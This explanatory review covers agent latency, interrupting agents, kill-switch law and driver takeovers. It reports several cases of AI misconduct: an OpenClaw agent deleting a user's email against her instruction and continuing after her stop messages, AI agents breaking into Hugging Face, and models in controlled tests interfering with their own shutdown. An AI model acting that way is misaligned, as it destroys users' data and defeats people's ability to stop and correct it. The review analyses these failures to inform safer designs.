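When thinking time counted, GPT-3.5 saved more than GPT-5, a much newer and stronger model. The fixed rules were far behind when the clock was paused, but they nearly matched GPT-5 and beat Claude when thinking time counted.

### A simulated phone that doesn't wait

The party request comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on everyday errands using a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, messaging, a calendar and a taxi service. Messages arrive and rides fall through while the agent is thinking, and it learns of these changes only when it begins its next step.

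Gaia2 has 800 original tasks, of which 160 test timing and last up to five minutes. An action is on time if it comes no more than 5 seconds before or 25 seconds after its target. If the number of glasses is due one minute after the messages go out, the agent must send it between 55 and 85 seconds after the messages. An agent that sleeps for exactly a minute has 25 seconds left to read the replies, count the guests and answer. If that takes three model calls of 10 seconds each, the answer is 5 seconds late. The agent could wake 10 seconds earlier, but might then miss the last replies.

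Froger and colleagues ran the timed tasks both with thinking time counted and with every answer treated as instant. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 8.1% of the tasks when thinking time counted and 26.7% when answers were treated as instant. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting went from 0% to 34.4%.

| Model | Tasks with many steps | Timed tasks, thinking time counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
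| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, extended thinking | 62.1% | 8.5% |

Stronger reasoning hurt GPT-5 on urgent tasks, but only because it took so long. With instant answers, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting did better than Claude 4 Sonnet. Extended thinking didn't hurt Claude, possibly because it also reduced the number of steps. More reasoning therefore seems harmful only when it adds more time than it saves.

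Faster answers alone would not be enough, since both models still failed about two-thirds or more of the timed tasks when their answers were instant. Some of these tasks need several actions within a few seconds, and the standard software allowed only one action per step. Froger and colleagues also tried software that lets a model call several tools at once. With it, GPT-5 at the low setting was more than three minutes faster on the average timed task, but its success rate fell slightly, from 2.3% to 1.0%. This may be because the time was not saved between the event and the deadline, where it would have mattered.

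### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

The models in Gaia2 date from 2025, but a newer model has the same problem. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared two models on six kinds of video game, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took an average of 19 seconds per response. Jev, a decision model that picks from a list of options without writing out any reasoning, took about half a second. While a model is deciding, the game keeps running with the model's last command still in force.

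| Game clock | GPT-6.1-sol, average score out of 100 | Jev, average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model thinks | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Running | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Running at double speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

A response time below one second can still be too slow. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the board position. The model took 0.82 seconds to answer, but the snake moved every 0.67 seconds, so by the time it turned left it had already moved forward, and the turn was fatal. Answering quickly did not guarantee a good score, however. The fastest model in the study answered in a quarter of a second and scored only 7.4, while the best took 0.8 seconds and scored 16.6.

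Pan and colleagues then used the slow model as a coach. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the games and wrote short instructions. One instruction was to keep an escape route open in Snake instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev then played without consulting the coach. After two rounds of coaching, its average score on new levels rose from 13.5 to 24.2, and it improved in all six games. Trying other moves in the paused copies seems to have been essential, because a round of instructions based only on Jev's failures did not raise its score.

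Jev still scored only about half as high as the slow model did with the clock paused. Coaching also needs situations that recur and that the coach can replay. A shopper's agent could learn general habits this way, such as drafting the answer before the last replies come in, but nobody can replay a real conversation to try a different reply.

The slow model can also help during the task. In the rescue simulation, Zheng and colleagues had a language model list several targets in advance, so the agent could start moving almost at once. A second model reviewed the agent's actions in the background and corrected them when the situation changed. This combination saved 44% of the objects' value, compared with 25% for the best language model working alone. Most of the gain came from planning ahead, which saved 40% without the reviewer.

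Fast models can't simply replace slow ones. Chen and colleagues found that Jev was as accurate as Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, at judging single steps of a task. But on long tasks, none of the four small decision models they tested succeeded more than 3.1% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the best language model.

### Cancelling a click when the screen has changed

A fast model can also watch for changes while the slow one makes the decisions. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces NightWatch, a system that does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small vision model answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether a dialog box has appeared and whether the button the agent wants to click is still there. Depending on the answers, the software can stop the agent's reasoning and restart it from the current screen, cancel a click,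 or wake the agent as soon as a page has loaded.

In one test, an agent had to click on a cyan square in a colour-matching game. The agent took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and the squares changed places in that time, so the click would have landed on an orange square. NightWatch cancelled the click, and the agent's next one was correct.

On 49 web tasks with changing pages, NightWatch raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%, or about two more tasks, but the rate varied by roughly that much between runs. NightWatch did not change the success rate of a smaller agent model. On 100 desktop tasks, where screens change less, success was about the same with and without NightWatch, but the average time per task fell from 666 seconds to 615. Most of that saving came from waking the agent sooner, since NightWatch cancelled only about three actions per hundred tasks.

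Su and colleagues also tested a simpler method that compares the pixels around a button just before each click. It lowered the success rate on the web tasks to 33.3%, mostly because it treated harmless updates as changes that mattered.

Restarting works only if the screen stays still long enough for the agent to finish. Suppose relevant changes happen at random, r times per second on average, and each decision takes t seconds. If every change forces the agent to start again, the average time until it completes a decision is

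(e^(rt) − 1) ÷ r

An agent that needs 6 seconds to decide, and starts over whenever the screen changes, takes an average of 6.6 seconds to finish if the screen changes at random every 30 seconds on average, but 38 seconds if it changes every 2 seconds on average. Halving the decision time to 3 seconds would cut those 38 seconds to 7. If the screen changes exactly every 5 seconds, the 6-second agent never finishes, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that such screens need a faster agent.

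NightWatch needs a separate watcher because a standard language model cannot take in new input while it is writing. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) instead runs several copies of one model at the same time with a shared memory. One copy can follow a video or a system log while another reasons, and each can read what the other has written so far. Existing Qwen models could work this way without extra training, but could not yet reliably design such arrangements themselves. The approach might also let an agent take in a user's new instructions partway through a task.

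### Negotiating against the clock and reading silence

An agent dealing with a person may have to notice how that person's behaviour changes with time. A seller who refuses an offer in the morning might accept it five minutes before a deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) call the skill this requires "temporal awareness", which means tracking how much time has passed and how much remains, anticipating how others will behave as it runs out, and adjusting one's own strategy.

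In one experiment, language models negotiated over several issues under strict real-time deadlines and adapted poorly to the time limits. The pattern held across models, negotiation settings and deadlines. A model that reasons well about the terms of a deal can therefore still negotiate badly if it ignores how little time is left. The negotiators were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to such a partner.

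A delay can also reveal what a partner knows. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, studied this with *The Mind*, a card game in which the players must put down numbered cards in ascending order without communicating. Suppose the last card was 20, you hold 50 and your partner has done nothing for 10 seconds. If your partner usually waits half a second for each number between the last card and their own, they would have played a 30 after about 5 seconds. The silence suggests that they hold something higher. Bayes' rule gives the probability that they hold a card k:

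P(k, given t seconds of silence) ∝ P(t seconds of silence, given k) × P(k)

In the model that Yang and colleagues used, a partner holding a 30 would still not have played after 10 seconds about 2% of the time, compared with 89% for a partner holding an 80. So if you hold a 50, you become more confident that yours is the lower card the longer your partner waits, and you play it once you are confident enough.

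Yang and colleagues had 150 people and several AI models play with simulated partners. This kind of inference best described how the larger models played, and how people played with the more sophisticated partners. Agents that played in real time through the same screen as the people reached similar success rates but took much longer.

The researchers conclude that people adapted to their partners while the models mostly did not. With partners that waited in proportion to the gap between cards, people's error rate fell from 18.8% in the first third of their cards to 12.6% in the last, while GPT-6's stayed at about 9.5%. The contrast is less convincing with partners that used Bayes' rule, where the error rate fell by about the same proportion for people (from 14.6% to 10.7%) and GPT-6 (from 10.0% to 7.2%). GPT-6 also started with fewer errors, which left it less room to improve.

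Silence is harder to interpret at work than in the game, where the partner is always present. A manager who hasn't answered after 20 minutes may be thinking, disagree or be at lunch, so an agent shouldn't treat silence as consent. People can also misread an agent's delay. Some users of Tan and colleagues' chatbot thought it was deliberating when the delay was artificial.

### Three causes of late answers

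An agent may answer late because it computes slowly, because it doesn't know how much time has passed, or because it knows but doesn't shorten its reasoning to meet the deadline. The evidence is strongest for slow computation. Reasoning models scored much higher on the same tasks in the rescue simulation, Gaia2 and the video games when their thinking time wasn't counted. Decision models largely avoid this delay, but they do poorly on long tasks.

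The evidence on models' sense of elapsed time is mixed. Yang and colleagues also tested text-only models by repeatedly telling them how long they had waited and asking whether to play. The models behaved differently depending on whether the updates came every second, half second or quarter second, as if they were responding partly to the number of messages instead of the elapsed time. Larger models were less sensitive to the update interval.

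Models can be better at estimating how long something else will take than how long they will take themselves. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on choosing how long to sleep before checking on simulated server jobs that took 35, 45 or 55 seconds on average. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them over 12 rounds of feedback, while GPT-5.1 was close from the start. Qwen3-Next always slept for 60 seconds, which was long enough but showed no learning. The instructions told the models to start cautiously and then reduce the wait, so some of the improvement may come from following them.

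Giving a model a clock doesn't make it fast enough. Agents in Gaia2 could check the time at any point, but GPT-5 at the high setting still failed every timed task.

It is less clear whether models can adjust their effort to a deadline. GPT-6.1-sol received timing information during the video games and still took 19 seconds per response, far too long for any of the games. But the testers had fixed its reasoning setting, as they had for GPT-5 in Gaia2, so neither model was entirely free to reason less. A better test would give a model the same problem several times, with a visible clock and deadlines of ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes, and let it decide how long to reason. If it reasoned for just as long each time, that would show it had failed to adjust.

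The software around a model can choose how much reasoning the model does. Froger and colleagues recommend shallow reasoning for routine steps and deeper reasoning only where a task needs it. An agent can also respond sooner by doing some of its work while it waits. The party agent has a minute with nothing to do while the guests reply, and could use it to count the early answers and draft its message. When the minute is up, it would only have to add the last few guests.

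## Stopping an agent that is already acting

An agent that acts quickly and gets something wrong is more dangerous than one that answers too late to be useful, because it keeps acting while its user is still working out what is happening. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a case on X, in which her agent began deleting her email and her messages did not stop it.

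### The inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces two of her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

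This had worked for weeks on what Yue called a "toy inbox". Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the whole still fits within what the model can process at once. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. Testing on a small inbox could not have revealed this problem because it appears only when the conversation gets long.

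The screenshot shows the agent running commands to find and delete old mail, one of them labelled "Nuclear option". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini. *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) quotes a second screenshot, in which she tells the agent that she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host". The agent admitted breaking her instruction and apologised.

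All of this evidence comes from Yue. PC Gamer (2026) raises the possibility that the episode wasn't real, but offers no evidence beyond her choice of words. Her posts leave out relevant facts, including when the deletions began, when the processes died and how many messages she lost.

Later accounts added details but disagree on how many emails were deleted. International Business Times UK reports that "thousands of messages" vanished, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says hundreds. Neither gives a source for its number. The news article also says the incident happened because OpenClaw has "root access", or full control of the computer, but an agent can delete email with access to the mail account alone. The root access claim seems to come from a joke by Elon Musk about people giving the agent root access to their entire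 lives.

The OECD summary also says that the agent ignored Yue's commands. It continued after she had sent them, but the screenshot doesn't show whether the model had read them. According to a reply on X quoted by PC Gamer, OpenClaw aborts its current task if the user sends only the word "stop", though the user may have to send it several times if tasks are queued. Yue never sent the word alone. If the reply is right, the software probably recognises that exact message and treats anything longer as ordinary conversation, which may have to wait. That is a poor design for an emergency, because people in a hurry are unlikely to remember which wording works.

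### Four meanings of "stop"

Yue tried two ways of stopping the agent, and only the second worked. Two other ways apply once an action has left the agent's computer.

| What the person does | In the inbox case | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to stop | Sends a message from the phone | An agent that hasn't read the message or doesn't comply |
| Halts the process | Kills the programs on the Mac mini | Requests already sent to the mail provider |
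| Cancels actions already issued | Withdraws a bulk deletion that is still in progress | Messages already deleted |
| Undoes completed actions | Restores messages from the trash | Messages deleted for good |

Only the first depends on the model's cooperation. The instruction to wait had the same weakness, because it was only text for the model to follow. A permission prompt would have survived compaction, because the surrounding software enforces it.

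In a report that Yue contributed to on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as the ability to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" what an agent does. They recommend that developers build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. They also report a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into chunks that someone can reverse as a unit. A command label in Yue's screenshot suggests that the agent was moving mail to the trash, so she may have been able to restore some of it, but she doesn't say in her posts whether she did.

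Killing a process can itself cause harm. If an agent has charged a customer but not yet recorded the order, a sudden halt leaves the customer without the goods, and a careless restart may charge them twice. Pausing between steps would be safer, if the agent still responds to pause commands. Bengio and colleagues describe a graduated scheme from IBM that first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and permanently shuts it down only in critical cases.

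### Estimating the damage

A simple estimate shows why slow stops are costly:

damage = rate of action × time to an effective stop

If an agent deletes two messages a second and a stop takes effect after 90 seconds, it deletes 180 messages in that time. Deletions continue until a stop takes effect, so a minute spent sending the agent instructions that don't work adds 120 deletions.

| Change | Messages lost |
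|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| The user stops the agent in half the time | 90 |
| The software allows one deletion every two seconds | 45 |
| Three-quarters of the messages can be restored | 45 |
| The software halts the agent after 20 deletions until the user replies | 20 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the rate at which Yue's agent worked. But whatever the real numbers are, the last remedy has the advantage of limiting the loss even if the user is asleep.

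The estimate assumes a steady stream of small actions. If one command deletes 5,000 messages at once, even a quick person will be too late to stop it, and only a check beforehand or a way to undo the command will help. The actions may also differ in importance, since losing one contract could be worse than losing 179 newsletters.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a cut-off

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The software followed fixed rules and did not use a language model, but the US securities regulator, the SEC, included an official timeline of the case in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

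A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function for splitting a customer's order into smaller ones. A change in 2005 had left the function unable to detect when the customer's order was complete, so it would keep sending orders indefinitely. On August 1, the server received 212 customer orders that triggered the function. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which lost it over $460 million.

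Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account that held them also collected positions from other sources. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The system stayed connected to the market while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well.

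The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the system. Stopping it first would have cost Knight much less. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes, although the loss did not build up evenly and Knight realised it only on the positions it was left holding.

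The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or roughly $2.5 million per second during the incident. At that pace, the faulty orders would have used up the limit in less than a second. An automatic cut-off at the limit might have prevented nearly all of the loss, at the risk of sometimes interrupting legitimate trading. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

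People could also have prevented the failure. From 8:01 am until the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had almost an hour and a half to act, but lost all of it at the first stage, noticing the problem.

Knight's failure can be a good argument for automatic limits, but it doesn't show that a short pause would have worked. The system had no such pause, and it would presumably have resumed sending orders after a five-second one. This kind of fault needs a halt that lasts until someone restarts the system. Even a perfect halt would have left Knight with the positions it had already taken.

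### A five-second pause in 2010

A short pause occurred during the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. A fund manager's algorithm was selling E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, first bought contracts and then sold them aggressively. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

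At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the official findings. FIA, a futures industry association, says the pause is meant to stop a chain reaction in which falling prices trigger automatic sell orders that push prices down further. During the pause, traders can enter new orders to match the waiting ones.

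In a response reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME said the pause ultimately led to the rally. That fits the sequence of events, but CME was defending its own safeguard, and we can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without the pause. Buyers might have returned anyway once prices fell far enough. The recovery was also incomplete. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA reports that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

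The pause did not stop the algorithm, which kept selling until 2:51. It also did not prevent a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, which began at about 2:45. To address such cases, the SEC approved a separate measure in June that halts trading in a share for five minutes across all US exchanges when its price moves by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

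Five seconds is too short for most people to understand an unexpected event. If the pause helped, it probably gave trading programs and people already watching a moment to place orders. The example may not apply well to agents, because a market has many other participants who may step in during a pause, while an inbox has only its owner. Five seconds would hardly have helped Yue, but a pause until she replied might have saved most of her mail.

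### Whether models respond to messages in the middle of a task

Yue's messages could work only if the model changed course partway through its task. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) tested this on mathematics and programming problems by interrupting openly available models at various points in their reasoning, with three kinds of intervention.

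In the first, the software ended the model's reasoning and made it answer at once. After early interruptions on hard problems, the answers were sometimes up to ten times longer than usual, because the models kept reasoning in the answer itself, or in code comments when the task was programming. Someone who had asked for an immediate answer would still have had to wait.

In the second, the models were asked to hurry. On harder problems, some abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

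The third changed the problem, for example by correcting a number. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often doubted that the correction was genuine and kept working on the original problem. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This fixed the failure on two easier sets of mathematics questions and helped somewhat on harder ones. The remedy is awkward for agents, though, because they also read web pages and emails written by strangers, and an agent that accepts every correction would be easy to hijack.

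In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act on websites. They gave six models 165 tasks and interrupted each task about 60% of the way through to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, while Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%.

In one task, the agent had to compare walking and driving times to a university. Partway through, the user specified a starting point. In the failed attempt, the agent received this information but didn't replace the starting point it had already entered in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route.

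These percentages don't measure how much harm the interruptions did. Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted agents with agents that never received the missing information, not with agents that had it from the start. Some of the failures would probably have happened anyway because the tasks were hard. Newer models may do better than those in either study.

More importantly, neither study measured how many more actions an agent takes after a user tells it to stop. A test could give an agent a long series of deletions in a simulated inbox, send a stop message at a random moment and count the deletions that follow. The test could also vary the wording, the length of the conversation and whether the message reaches the model at once or only after the current task ends. The results would show whether the model failed to comply or the software delivered the message too late, which Yue's screenshots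 cannot show.

### What the law requires

There are still few laws about stopping AI systems. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 laws, policies and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can bring it to a halt in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and can override or reverse its output. These rules were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. A personal email assistant would probably not count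 as high-risk.

Article 14 does not specify how soon the system must halt after someone presses the stop button. Its requirement that the system halt in a safe state may rule out some very slow stops, but it could also justify a delay, since an abrupt halt is not always safe.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that two congressmen introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after certain incidents, including when a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, or when a system interferes in any way with its own shutdown.

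The bill sets no deadline for the halt itself, though it sets several for other steps. A company would have 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. After an order, it would have to preserve records, notify users and confirm that it had complied "as soon as practicable". Fines of up to $20 million a day would discourage long delays, but an automated system can do a lot of damage in less than a day. At Knight's average pace, losses would pass the bill's $100 million threshold in about ten minutes, and only then could the Secretary consider an order on that ground.

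An individual order can be more specific. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which affected far more people than the government had targeted.

### Where a halt takes effect and what it misses

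Perez argues that the image of a kill switch is misleading because it suggests that one action in one place stops everything. Stopping a system requires the technical means, the authority to use them, evidence that justifies doing so and the knowledge to judge that evidence. With agents, these may belong to different people. A user can close an app, a company can revoke an agent's passwords or its access to tools, and a cloud provider can switch off the computers it runs on. Stopping the agent at one of these points may leave its activity running elsewhere.

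One of Perez's examples is the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, but it didn't know who was behind it and had no way to halt the agents themselves. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

Agents may also resist being stopped. Knight's software was hard to stop because nobody understood the fault, but it did nothing to prevent people from disconnecting it. In controlled tests that Perez cites, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Nothing in Yue's posts suggests that her agent did so. A control that works without the agent's cooperation is even more important for agents that might interfere.

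A stop button can also fail because nobody presses it. Perez describes how a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The button would presumably have worked instantly, so almost all of the delay came before anyone decided to act.

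To find out how often people stop AI systems that are causing harm, Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, people usually lacked the legal authority to stop harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and the technical means to stop physical harms and agents. The 80% figure may be too high for AI failures in general, because people are less likely to report a failure that someone stopped before it did much harm.

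Perez proposes that developers and operators maintain a way to stop an agent at each point where a halt is possible, and also proposes backup measures for when a stop fails. These proposals address who can stop a system and where, but do not specify how fast a stop has to be.

A single time limit for all agents would probably be a bad rule, although some regulations for automated cars do specify how much warning a driver must get. Ninety seconds hardly matters for an agent that drafts documents, but it would have cost Knight about $15 million. Perez points out that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can make that time acceptable. The damage estimate gives a similar limit for agents:

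highest safe rate = acceptable damage ÷ time to an effective stop

If Yue could accept losing 50 messages and needed 90 seconds to stop the agent, the software should allow at most 33 deletions a minute. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop the faulty orders. To stay within the account's $2 million limit for that long, the orders could have added only about $44,000 in positions a minute. At their average pace, they added that much in a fiftieth of a second. No broker could trade that slowly, so the cut-off would have to be automatic.

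## Taking back control of an automated car

A driver who takes over from an automated car has to start steering at once, often at motorway speed, whereas a broker can disconnect a faulty trading system first and find out what went wrong afterwards. Researchers have probably studied the handoff from car to driver more closely than any other between a machine and a person.

The driver's job depends on the level of automation. In a level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without being asked. In a level 3 car, the driver may do something else, such as reading, until the car issues a takeover request.

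### The standard experiment

In most experiments, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. The experimenter gives the volunteer another activity, such as reading, watching a film or typing on a tablet. Then a sound, light or vibration prompts the volunteer to take over because of a hazard, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane. The hazard is a set number of seconds ahead, called the time budget.

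Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the volunteer's first action to control the car. Many researchers record that action when the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its range.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, the lowest was 0.69 and the highest 19.79. Their standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, which does not include the variation among individual drivers within each group.

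### What makes drivers slower or faster

Some of the studies tested two conditions that differed in only one respect, which gives the best evidence about causes.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 seconds |
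| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 seconds |
| Warning by sound instead of by light alone* | −1.41 seconds |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers using handheld devices take over more slowly, partly because they have to move their arms to the controls. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move from the other activity to the controls than to notice and understand the request to take over. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently.

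The effect of the time budget is harder to interpret. Drivers with more time may be slower because they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. In one experiment, people who only had to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, people shown a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. The second group could presumably have reacted much faster, but had no reason to.

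Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied 26 drivers who faced no emergency and could set their own pace. The drivers travelled at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a second task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The second task made their responses slower and more varied.

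### Why the average misleads

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres a second. If it kept that speed, it would travel these distances before the driver's first action:

| Takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| 0.69 seconds (fastest average in the 129 studies) | 25 metres |
| 2.72 seconds (overall average) | 98 metres |
| 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's study) | 928 metres |

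The slowest drivers determine whether a warning 250 metres before an obstacle, or about seven seconds, is early enough. Suppose 95 out of 100 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and the other five take 12.5. The average is 3 seconds, so a designer who planned for the average driver might think the warning leaves plenty of time, but five drivers would hit the obstacle.

The experiment could even make this group look faster than it is. If the simulation ends with the crash, the five slow drivers have no takeover time, and the researchers report an average of 2.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that studies with a collision ahead left out people who did not react at all. They found that groups with longer average times also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82, so the average contains some information about slow drivers. But they say they cannot tell from their results what time budget would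 be safe, since accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

Other features of the experiments could bias the results in either direction. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where volunteers may not hurry because a crash hurts nobody. But most studies tested the same people more than once, and the table shows how much faster people are the second time. Volunteers also know that something will probably happen within the hour. Someone who has commuted in an automated car for a year without a request to take over is likely to be paying less attention to the driving.

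### Touching the wheel and regaining control

A driver is usually counted as having taken over once they turn the wheel by two degrees, even if they haven't noticed the lorry in the next lane. Several studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload could react quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard.

Drivers seem to take over better when they have more time. Liang (2025) credits the 2019 meta-analysis with showing that longer time budgets lead to better takeovers as well as slower ones, but the meta-analysis measured only how long people took. The evidence on quality comes from earlier work that the meta-analysis cites, including Radlmayr and Bengler's 2015 review of eleven studies.

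A driver's control of the car can remain unsteady long after they first act. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) tested drivers in a simulator that returned control either at regular intervals or after the driver had been looking away from the road. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. Their gaze also remained unsettled for some time if they had been looking away before the handoff, but was steadier when the handoff was predictable.

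These drivers could keep the car on the road in the meantime. But a driver who acts within three seconds may need another half minute before steering normally, and at 130 km/h the car covers more than a kilometre in that time. A driver who has to change lanes around an obstacle may still be working out where the other cars are.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system that Uber had added. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System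 and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay | Still looking down |
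| About 1 | Continues the delay without sounding an alert | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The software recognised the danger 4.4 seconds after it first detected the pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

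Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When avoiding a collision seemed to require very hard braking, the software waited before acting, which gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained afterwards and braking within the software's limit could not prevent the crash, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gently.

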